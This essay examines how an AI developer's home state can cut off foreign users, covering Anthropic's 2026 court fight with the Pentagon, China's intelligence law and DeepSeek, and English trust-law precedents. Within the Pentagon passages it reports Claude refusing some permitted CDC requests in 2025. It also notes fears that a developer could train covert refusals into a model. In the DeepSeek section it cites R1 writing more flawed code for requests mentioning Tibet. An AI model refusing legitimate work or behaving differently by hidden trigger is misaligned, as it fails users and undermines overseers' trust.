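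An interest in foreign sales also protects rich customers better than poor ones. Suppose that giving in to an order would cost a company 1 per cent of its sales in the country affected, and that fighting the order would cost $20 million. If the company sells $10 billion a year in Germany, fighting saves it $100 million in sales. If it sells $50 million a year in Kenya, fighting saves only $500,000, so it would lose less by giving in. An impartial trustee would give Kenyans' claims the same weight as Germans'. Apple's record in China shows that an interest in foreign sales can also lead a company to give way to a foreign government at the expense of that country's people.

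Commercial pressure has done the most good where it has led companies to give up control. Microsoft cannot hand over readable data if only the customer has the encryption key. It can still close the customer's account, but some suppliers now limit that power by letting other companies run their software. Bleu, a French company set up by Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's services on separate machines, and the defence company Thales does the same with Google's. Both services still need updates from America. Microsoft's technical director told the Assemblée nationale that, without updates, serious risks would take several six-month periods to build up, but Chatelain cited an estimate by France's cybersecurity agency that a flaw takes five days on average to find and exploit.

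An AI steward could offer foreigners similar protection by letting a trusted operator abroad run its model on the operator's own computers. That would require exporting the model's weights, which the US government has clearer authority to control.

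## The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses of Claude

Anthropic spent much of 2026 in court because it would not sell Claude to the US government on the government's terms. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic agreed to most of this but kept two exclusions, and the government labelled the company a risk to national security. No AI steward is known to have faced worse consequences for resisting its home state, though one of the two exclusions protects only Americans.

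### From contract to ultimatum

Most of the facts come from emails and sworn statements set out in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than the public, which let them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, attack computer systems and do some intelligence collection. The terms still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses a target and strikes without a human decision. Both limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude.

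In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but not those two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

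Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each exclusion. He thought AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can lawfully buy records of people's movements, and a model could combine millions of them into a file on each person. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control them.

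A military operation abroad made the department more suspicious. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic filed press reports identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation when talking to a defence software vendor. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

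On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin thought these threats were inconsistent, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential. A defender of Hegseth could reply that a supplier is most dangerous when the military depends on it and can't control it.

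Hegseth chose the label, so no court has decided whether the Act would have supported his other threat. The Act lets the government put defence orders first, but that power does not clearly extend to making a company delete contract terms or train a new model that refuses fewer requests.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that access. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave some agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and forbade anyone who did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work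 unrelated to the military, such as payroll.

Hegseth's formal decisions on 3 March, made under two statutes, were narrower. They barred Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and gave judgment for Anthropic on 27 August. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. Its judges were unwilling to manage the military's purchases during a war to protect one company's finances, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v.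 United States Department of War*. The court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September.

| | Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last verb in the list of threats | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
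| Notice to the company | Unlawfully late | Prompt enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that a company openly negotiating over its terms did not fit that description. Section 4713 covers any person who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse some tasks. RedState reported that he accepted that the company did so "with noble intentions". But he thought motive was irrelevant because the law concerns what a supplier does to a product, not why, according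 to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. The First Amendment forbids officials to punish a company for its speech. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial motive, and that the government failed to prove it would have acted the same way without them. She relied on a memorandum in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused its exclusion. He noted that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years and still won the $200 million agreement, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The department acted only when negotiations failed.

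Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view. Two days before Amodei published his refusal, Hegseth said what he would do if Anthropic refused the clause. But Lin had evidence against that view. The government told her it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever contract it signed, in which case accepting the clause would not have removed the risk. The ban on all business with Anthropic is also hard to explain as a response to a contract term. Lin had to rule on that ban, whereas the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from the department's supply chain.

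### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought that Congress had passed the law to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that it did not cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her as writing that, after this ruling, a contractor must agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not decide whether the government had also violated the First Amendment.

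Her reading follows the way people usually understand lists. If an airport sign forbids "knives, guns or other objects", nobody thinks it forbids books. "Otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage and malicious functions, so it plausibly means something hostile too. The majority's best reply is that the same list includes extracting data, which a supplier can do without malice. Frazier (2026) objected in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

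The majority's reading also covers a great many products. A lorry maker that limits its vehicles to 90 miles an hour has deliberately restricted how they work, and almost every AI developer has done the same with its products. The Secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But he makes those findings himself, and the judges gave them considerable deference.

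On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that he had skipped the advance notice Congress required. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

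The full court had not ruled by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, contractors must in the meantime keep Claude out of the defence work that the surviving designation covers, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

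### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's main argument is about democracy. Voters elect the president, not Amodei, Congress writes the laws of war into American law, and courts can punish officers who break them. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the competing risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Amodei accepted much of this in his February statement, which recognised that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

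Letting every supplier add its own rules would also be unworkable. If 20 suppliers each excluded two lawful uses, an officer planning an operation would have to check up to 40 private prohibitions as well as the law. Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other part in operations, but a commander under missile attack could not wait for such a call.

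The second argument is about reliability. Officials feared that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", because Anthropic trains Claude and had disagreed with the department about its use. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updated versions. Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, though the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

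The department tests each new model before using it, but tests can miss rare failures. If a model refuses one in 5,000 requests of a certain kind, a test of 1,000 such requests has about an 82 per cent chance of finding no refusals. *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that government lawyers made a similar point in court, calling AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque". This applies to every developer's models, however, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than the others. Its case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on whether officials trusted the company.

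Both arguments are good reasons for the department to buy from someone else, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Thayer (2026), who defends the government's position, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

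Declining a lawful use does not normally make a supplier a threat. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer stopped supplying its products for executions, which are lawful in many American states. Prisons had to find other suppliers, but Pfizer's refusal didn't make its drugs unsafe for prison hospitals. Anthropic's case is harder in one respect, because an AI supplier can train its objections into the next version of a model, where the buyer may not notice them. That risk could justify keeping Claude out of weapons and contractors' work on them, but not banning it from a boot company's payroll office.

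The department also said it did not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the exclusions would have restricted it little, and the dispute was mostly about who had the authority to set limits. The government might still reasonably refuse to write a supplier's limits into a contract, because its needs could change and officers might disagree about what counts as mass surveillance. For the same reasons, Anthropic had grounds to want more than a statement of the department's current intentions.

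### What OpenAI and Google accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had all won agreements in 2025 with the same $200 million ceiling. OpenAI announced a new deal with the department within hours of Anthropic's punishment.

OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but said that its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Its stated principles were close to Anthropic's. The main difference was that OpenAI tied its limits largely to existing law and department policy, whereas Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would apply even to lawful uses. OpenAI also relied on its own technical safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memorandum to his staff. He was criticising a rival that had just taken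 his customer, but he was right that a limit defined by existing law adds little protection when the law permits the harmful use.

Google had once promised more than either. Its 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons and any surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", a standard that applies regardless of nationality. Google dropped both pledges in February 2025. Some employees of Google and OpenAI, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

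### Whom the two exclusions protect

If the department had wanted Claude to search a city's phone records and build a file on every resident, Anthropic's exclusion would have stopped this in Boston but not in Nairobi. In his February statement, Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, which the company's terms already allowed. A cosmopolitan steward could have excluded mass surveillance of any population. Google's old principle came closer to doing so.

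Anthropic has a better defence of this difference than favouritism. A government that watches its own people can use what it learns to intimidate opponents and stay in power, and foreigners would also suffer if the world's strongest military escaped democratic control. This argument supports putting domestic surveillance first, but it doesn't justify leaving foreigners unprotected. American agencies can use a file on someone in Nairobi to put her on a sanctions list or help an ally arrest her. Anthropic may also have thought it could not win a wider exclusion. That would be reasonable in a negotiation, but a steward for humanity should tell foreigners that it traded away their protection.

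The exclusion of autonomous weapons does more to protect foreigners, who are most of the people near American military targets. But Amodei based it on Claude's unreliability, and he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important to national defence. The protection is therefore temporary, since his objection would no longer apply if a later Claude could tell a soldier from a farmer as well as a trained officer can, whatever the war was about.

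Anthropic did not raise the same objection to other military work. RedState reported that the company's terms allowed weapons development, although Michael said the opposite on television on 20 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). RedState favours the administration, so it had little reason to make Anthropic look more cooperative. Its account also fits the permissions for cyberattacks and foreign intelligence that Lin described. Freedom Bunker also relayed a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Claude in its war with Iran after the talks collapsed. In these choices, Anthropic sides with the United States and sets limits on how it will help, rather than staying neutral between nations.

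The refusal was still costly, and Anthropic made it openly and challenged the punishment by lawful means. The company, which as a litigant was not a neutral source, estimated that all the measures together would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It proved able to bear the loss, since it raised $81.3 billion in its November flotation, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But Amodei could not have known in February how investors would react, and accepting the clause would have been much safer. Anthropic's motives are harder to judge because, unlike Yahoo, it refused in public and could hope to win customers who admired its stand, but the risk was no smaller for that.

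After winning in California, Anthropic said it wanted to work with the government "so all Americans benefit from this technology", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. The company was addressing its own government and may have chosen its words to please officials. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a steward that also refused to help with mass surveillance of foreigners would risk the same label, and the people it was protecting could not defend it by voting.

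## China's intelligence law and Chinese AI developers

A hospital in Nairobi that fears the US government will cut off its access to American AI models can use a Chinese model instead. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, runs a free chatbot and publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. But Chinese developers have a home state too, and many foreigners believe that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires them to spy for it.

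### What the National Intelligence Law requires

China's legislature adopted the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017) on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. Its famous Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. A draft published in May had explicitly listed enterprises. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, counted their removal as a softening, whereas Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, thinks the drafters chose the general word "organisations" so that the law would cover every kind of organisation.

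Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies call on this duty by requiring "necessary support, assistance and cooperation" in particular cases. An officer who wants a foreign user's conversations with a chatbot can ask the developer for help under Article 14. With the right approval and papers, he can also question the developer's staff and read its files under Article 16. Article 17 lets him borrow its communications equipment and premises, though the agency must return them and pay for any damage.

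An engineer who obstructs an intelligence officer faces a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and prosecution if her conduct amounts to a crime. Leaking secrets about intelligence work carries the same penalties, so she would take a serious risk by warning the user. Tanner pointed out that the law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from a failure to help. So she can't tell whether a polite refusal is an offence.

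Article 8 of the law requires the intelligence agencies to act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the rights of individuals and organisations. Officers who abuse their powers face punishment, and Article 27 lets anyone report them and forbids retaliation. But the law gives companies no procedure for suspending a demand while a court considers it, and Tanner thought they might be able to complain only to the agencies themselves.

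### Other duties about data and content

The later Data Security Law of 2021 deals with data more directly. Article 35 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crime. Article 36 prohibits giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the Chinese government's approval. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, noted that Article 36 covers all data, however harmless, and that a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its licence for violating it.

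If a Kenyan prosecutor asked DeepSeek for a fraudster's chat logs, the company would need Beijing's permission to hand them over. American law also stops companies from giving the contents of messages directly to most foreign governments, but the Chinese restriction is broader because it covers every kind of data.

AI developers must also control what their models write. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or undermine national unity. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not those offered only abroad. A 2024 technical standard turned the rules into tests. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of at least 300 questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of another 300 that it should, some of them about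 politics and history. The second test is meant to stop developers from passing the first with a model that refuses everything.

### Whether every Chinese company is an arm of the state

Many Western commentators have concluded from Article 7 that no Chinese company is independent. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, claimed that China had announced it would compel its citizens and companies to steal the world's secrets. The Jamestown Foundation's *TikTok* (2024) said that ByteDance, TikTok's parent, had "no practical means, legal or otherwise," to resist the Communist Party.

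Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, commissioned a reply from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm. In an opinion of May 2018, which Huawei filed with American regulators, the firm said that Chinese law did not let the state force Huawei to plant back doors in its equipment, and that the intelligence law did not cover Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. According to the Financial Times, a Chinese vice-minister, Zhang Yesui, later told reporters that Beijing asks companies to obey local laws abroad. His assurance is hard to rely on, since a government can privately ask companies to do something different.

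Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, found the law firm's opinion unconvincing in *The Zhong Lun Declaration* (2019). He concluded that China could still force Huawei to build a back door, as Wccftech's *US Legal Expert* reported. But another American scholar, Jacques deLisle, largely supported Huawei.

*Lawfare by proxy*, a critique by the Czech research group Sinopsis, attacked the independence of Zhong Lun's opinion because one of its authors belonged to the Communist Party. This is weak evidence, since the Party has about 100 million members. The group's better argument was that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk disbarment and prison. Zhong Lun could hardly have published the opposite conclusion, so its opinion would probably have been much the same whether or not it was correct. Huawei also advertised a review by the British firm Clifford Chance, which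 had expressly said it was not giving an opinion on Chinese law.

Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation website China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that both sides were wrong to treat Article 7 as decisive. He doubted that its drafters meant to make everyone gather information. The article itself sets no penalty for failing to help. Its phrase "in accordance with law" may refer to other statutes, including China's privacy law, and Article 11 describes intelligence mainly as information about foreign-backed threats to national security. Tanner had read the law more broadly, because Article 2 links intelligence work to almost any national interest, including economic development. But Daum accepted that a company would struggle to resist a direct request from the security services, whatever the article meant.

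Carlsson reached the same conclusion by a different argument. She wrote that the law confirmed an existing practice, and that people comply because the state has power over them, not because of any statute. Someone who has moved abroad and changed nationality may still have parents or property in China. Brookings' *Party Leadership and Rule of Law in the Xi Jinping Era* (2019) described how Xi Jinping had made the Party's command over the legal system explicit. If officials can direct the courts, a court's reading of Article 7 matters little.

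Daum's account is the most convincing. It implies that Chinese companies cannot reassure foreigners with a better legal opinion, and that Beijing could not reassure them by repealing Article 7. However, the state's ability to compel any company does not make every company its agent, because the state still has to decide which of thousands of companies are worth compelling.

### Evidence of actual compulsion

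The clearest documented case predates the law by 13 years. In 2004 Yahoo's Chinese operation gave the authorities information about the email account of Shi Tao, a journalist. He had sent a foreign website the Party's instructions on how to cover the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Yahoo said it had to obey local law. Three years later it fought the US government in secret over warrantless surveillance. Its willingness to resist a government depended a good deal on whether it had a court to appeal to.

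A later case affected people outside China. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Xinjiang Jin, who worked in China for the video company Zoom as its contact with the security services. They alleged that he had shut down meetings held in the United States to commemorate Tiananmen. Zoom dismissed him and acknowledged that he had passed on information about a few users abroad. Jin has not stood trial, but Zoom's admission does not depend on a verdict. The case shows that incorporation in the United States does not protect a company's users if it has staff whom Chinese officials can pressure.

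The evidence against Huawei is thinner. A congressional committee that investigated the company in 2012 warned about what Huawei might do but did not establish that it had spied for Beijing. Cory, a trade consultant who is very critical of China, told the commission that public evidence could not settle whether Beijing deliberately uses companies abroad to gather data. He thought the secrecy was the problem, because China has no transparency rules that would reveal when the state gains access. He is right that the absence of known cases does little to rule this practice out, but it also doesn't show that the practice exists.

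Chinese companies have sometimes resisted pressure to share data. In 2019 Alibaba and Tencent reportedly refused to give customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every company is an arm of the state. But the resistance did not last. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks, regulators had stopped the flotation of Alibaba's finance affiliate, Ant, which would have been the largest in history. By 2021 Ant was sharing consumer credit data with the central bank.

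### DeepSeek's aims and its users' data

DeepSeek has made no promise as strong as OpenAI's. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funds it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In 2024 he told the Chinese outlet Waves that he wanted to build artificial general intelligence and that AI should be cheap enough for everyone to use. He also said that China should contribute to technology instead of free-riding on others' inventions, and that DeepSeek would keep publishing its models. These aims are partly for the world and partly for his country. He is barely a steward by the standard of OpenAI's Charter, but by publishing DeepSeek's models he gives foreigners more of his product than OpenAI does.

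People who use DeepSeek's own app depend on the Chinese state's restraint to keep their conversations private. According to the company's privacy policy, it stores personal data in China, including what users type and upload. The dispute over whether the intelligence law reaches foreign subsidiaries therefore hardly matters to these users, because intelligence officers can obtain their conversations within China.

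Foreign regulators soon objected. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek in January 2025, after the company said European law did not apply to it. South Korea's regulator found that the app had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The app had sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had used Volcano Engine to improve its service. It stopped sending the prompts and returned to Korean app stores in April. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful, because DeepSeek had not shown that Germans' data would be as safe in China as European law requires.

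These findings concern consent and legal risk. None of the three regulators published evidence that Chinese intelligence had read anyone's conversations. In June 2025, an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, but gave the public no proof.

### Limits on travel, takeovers and releases

The state's control over the people who build the models is better documented than its use of their data. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that travellers might reveal secrets or that the US government might detain them as bargaining chips. In March The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports and that officials were screening investors who wanted to meet the company.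 Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

The Chinese founders of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. China's commerce ministry announced a review in January 2026. In March newspapers reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China, and in April the state planning agency prohibited the sale. *The National Security Internet* (Chander 2026) lists moving out of China among the strategies companies use to escape suspicion, but Beijing still had power over Manus's founders after the company moved.

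Evidence of direct control over what DeepSeek releases is weaker. In August 2025 newspapers reported that officials had encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical failures delayed the model. If so, foreigners waited longer for the model because of China's industrial policy. But the reports described encouragement, not a ban, and DeepSeek kept publishing weights. Beijing could use export controls to stop it. In 2020, while TikTok was under pressure to sell its American business, Beijing added some AI technologies to its list of controlled exports, and it could add others.

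### How American powers compare

Beijing and Washington fear each other's companies for similar reasons. Chander describes both a Chinese programme called "Delete America", which replaces American technology in China, and the American law that ordered TikTok's sale. The comparison below covers the FBI's national security letters and Section 702, the foreign surveillance law, as Congress renewed it in 2024.

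| | Chinese intelligence law | Section 702 | National security letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court review | No independent court | Judges approve the rules each year, not each target | Only if someone goes to court |
| Public refusal | May count as obstruction or a leak | Secret, but the company can appeal | Usually gagged, but the company can challenge the gag |
| Reach abroad | Citizens anywhere; foreign subsidiaries disputed | Foreigners abroad who use American services | Records that American companies hold |
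| Who is protected | Everyone on paper | Mainly Americans and people in the United States | Some limits protect only Americans' free speech |

Cory contrasted China with the United States, where companies face warrants, independent judges and public reporting. His description is accurate for ordinary criminal cases but too generous for foreign intelligence. American intelligence agencies had about 292,000 targets under Section 702 in 2024. No judge approved those targets individually, and people abroad whose messages the agencies read would probably never know.

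Even so, in 2011 the American court found part of the programme unconstitutional because it was sweeping up tens of thousands of purely domestic messages, and the government had to change its methods. No Chinese court is known to have done anything comparable. The ruling protected Americans, though, and benefited foreigners only incidentally.

American and Chinese companies differ in what they can do after publicly refusing a state demand. Yahoo had to keep its case secret, but it got a hearing and an appeal. Tanner mentioned the many lawsuits that American companies and foundations had brought over national security letters. A Chinese developer could not count on any of this. DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024), a study from an American research group, considered China's combination of "legal and extra-legal" pressure on its companies unique. The claim about extra-legal pressure needs some qualification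 after the Pentagon dispute, in which a judge found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. But Anthropic could sue, and it kept publishing its criticisms during the lawsuit.

On paper, China's law treats foreigners and citizens more equally than American law does. Article 8 requires respect for the rights of individuals without distinguishing citizens from foreigners, whereas Section 702 openly favours Americans. Since 2022 the United States has also let some foreigners, including Europeans, take complaints about surveillance to a special review body, but Kenyans do not qualify. China's equality mostly reflects how little protection its own citizens have, which does not help foreigners. Chinese citizens can't enforce Article 8 before an independent judge, and they also have a duty to help the intelligence agencies.

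### What publishing the weights can and cannot do

Liang's policy of releasing models openly protects foreigners from being denied access better than any promise could. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell it. Beijing could forbid the next release, but it cannot recall a copy of R1 already downloaded to a server in Nairobi. Lutnick's letter worked because Claude's weights were on computers that Anthropic controlled, and he needed to write to only one company.

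The protection helps people with money and engineers most. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up 671 gigabytes, about 42 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. To run it, a hospital would need to buy a server costing hundreds of thousands of dollars or rent one from a company that also has a home state. DeepSeek also published smaller versions that run on a single graphics card, but they are less capable. A copy does not improve by itself, so if a state stopped new releases, foreigners would be left with an ageing model.

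Open release also solves most of the disclosure problem for those who run their own copy, because their questions never reach the developer. This is a stronger safeguard than the one TikTok offered Congress. Chander recounts that TikTok proposed to keep Americans' data on American servers, and that Congress still insisted on new owners. But open release does not protect people who use DeepSeek's app or free the company from its duties to the state. Officials can still ask its engineers what they know about weaknesses in a model that thousands of foreign companies have installed.

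DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid or distort subjects such as Tiananmen, so it does this even on a foreign computer. Outsiders can partly undo this training. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 on about 300 topics that China censors and published the result. Other effects are harder to notice. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time in ordinary tests, but 27 per cent of the time when the request mentioned that the system was in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek intended this, and suggested that it might be an unplanned side effect of political training. If so, a Tibetan clinic running its own copy, beyond the reach of any Chinese official, could still get worse software because of Chinese law.

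Because DeepSeek releases its weights openly, it cannot refuse anyone access to its models. A steward may have good reasons to keep a dangerous model from an unvetted laboratory, but it cannot do so once the weights are public, nor can it withdraw a model that turns out to be unsafe. Giving up that control may be reasonable for a model like R1. For a model that can break into hospitals as well as Mythos can, a trustee for humanity would have to weigh the risk that its own state will cut foreigners off from the model against the risk that criminals will use the openly released copy to attack them.

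## What trust law does when the home state forbids performance

A home state can order a steward to cut off foreigners only while the steward controls the model they use. If the steward obeys, some of those foreigners may sue. The nearest precedent is *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v Bankers Trust Co*, decided in 1987 and reported in 1989. On 8 January 1986, President Reagan blocked all Libyan government property in the possession or control of Americans, including American banks' overseas branches. Bankers Trust, a New York bank, held dollar accounts in New York and London for the state-owned Libyan Arab Foreign Bank. The Libyan bank asked for its money in London and sued there when Bankers Trust refused.

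The London account held $131.5 million. Bankers Trust had also agreed to check the New York account at 2 p.m. each day, leave $500,000 in it and move the rest to London in multiples of $100,000. That afternoon the New York account held $161,997,000, so $161.4 million was due to go to London, according to *Freezing Foreign Bank Accounts*, a note in a British law journal. Reagan did not make his order until 4.10 p.m. Mr Justice Staughton held that Bankers Trust should have made the transfer and ordered it to pay both sums, more than $292 million in all.

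English law governed the London account because Bankers Trust kept it in London, and English law did not forbid payment. Bankers Trust argued that banks settle dollar payments of this size through New York, where paying would have been illegal. Staughton answered that the customer could demand cash in London. The London balance would have weighed about 1.3 tonnes in $100 notes, so paying it in cash would have been inconvenient, but it was lawful. In *Banco San Juan Internacional Inc v Petroleos De Venezuela SA* (2020), another English judge, Cockerill, cited Staughton's view that a company is not excused merely because preparing to perform would break another country's law. Ellinger observed in *Banks and Extra-Territorial Orders* that when the Libyans sued a second New York bank, the judge in effect followed Staughton.

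Bankers Trust now had to disobey either an English judgment or an American order. The US Treasury resolved the conflict on 9 October 1987 by licensing the bank to pay, according to MEES's *US Allows Bankers Trust to Repay Libya* (1987). The British government had done little for the Libyans. In *US Freeze of Libyan Assets* (1986), Kelly, a British Treasury official, told the Chancellor that Britain had been as helpful to the Americans as its "ambivalence" about the freeze allowed. The Bank of England had given the Americans the names of possible expert witnesses. The Libyans owed their victory to an independent court in a country that had not joined the freeze.

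### Where the steward has to perform

English law excuses a company when the forbidden act has to happen in the country that forbids it. In the Court of Appeal's *Ralli Brothers v. Compania Naviera Sota y Aznar* (1920), English merchants had hired a Spanish ship to carry jute from Calcutta to Barcelona for £50 a ton. They paid half in London, and the buyers of the jute were to pay the rest in Spain. But Spain had capped the freight at 875 pesetas a ton, well below the agreed price. The shipowners sued the merchants in England for the difference and lost, because paying it in Spain would have been a crime there. Lord Justice Scrutton thought people who promise to do something abroad normally mean they will do it if it is legal there. He added that England should not "assist or sanction the breach of the laws of other independent States".

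Suppose a Nairobi hospital has a contract with an American steward under English law, and Washington bans service to Kenya. The result depends on what the steward promised:

| Steward's promise | Where it performs | Likely result in an English court |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from servers in Virginia | United States | Excused while the ban lasts |
| Run the model on servers in Nairobi | Kenya | Pays damages |
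| Run it in Nairobi, using updates prepared in California | Kenya | Probably pays damages |

In the last case, preparing the updates probably only equips the steward to perform, like fetching banknotes from New York. The first case is less certain than it looks, because the hospital could argue that the steward performs wherever doctors receive the answers. A steward can avoid most of these arguments by choosing California law for its contracts and reserving a right to suspend service when export law requires it.

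Even a hospital that won would be worse off than the Libyans, who got the money they wanted, because it would probably receive damages instead of the model. English judges rarely order a company to carry on a business, and would be especially reluctant if its engineers could go to prison at home for obeying. The hospital could collect damages only where the steward had assets.

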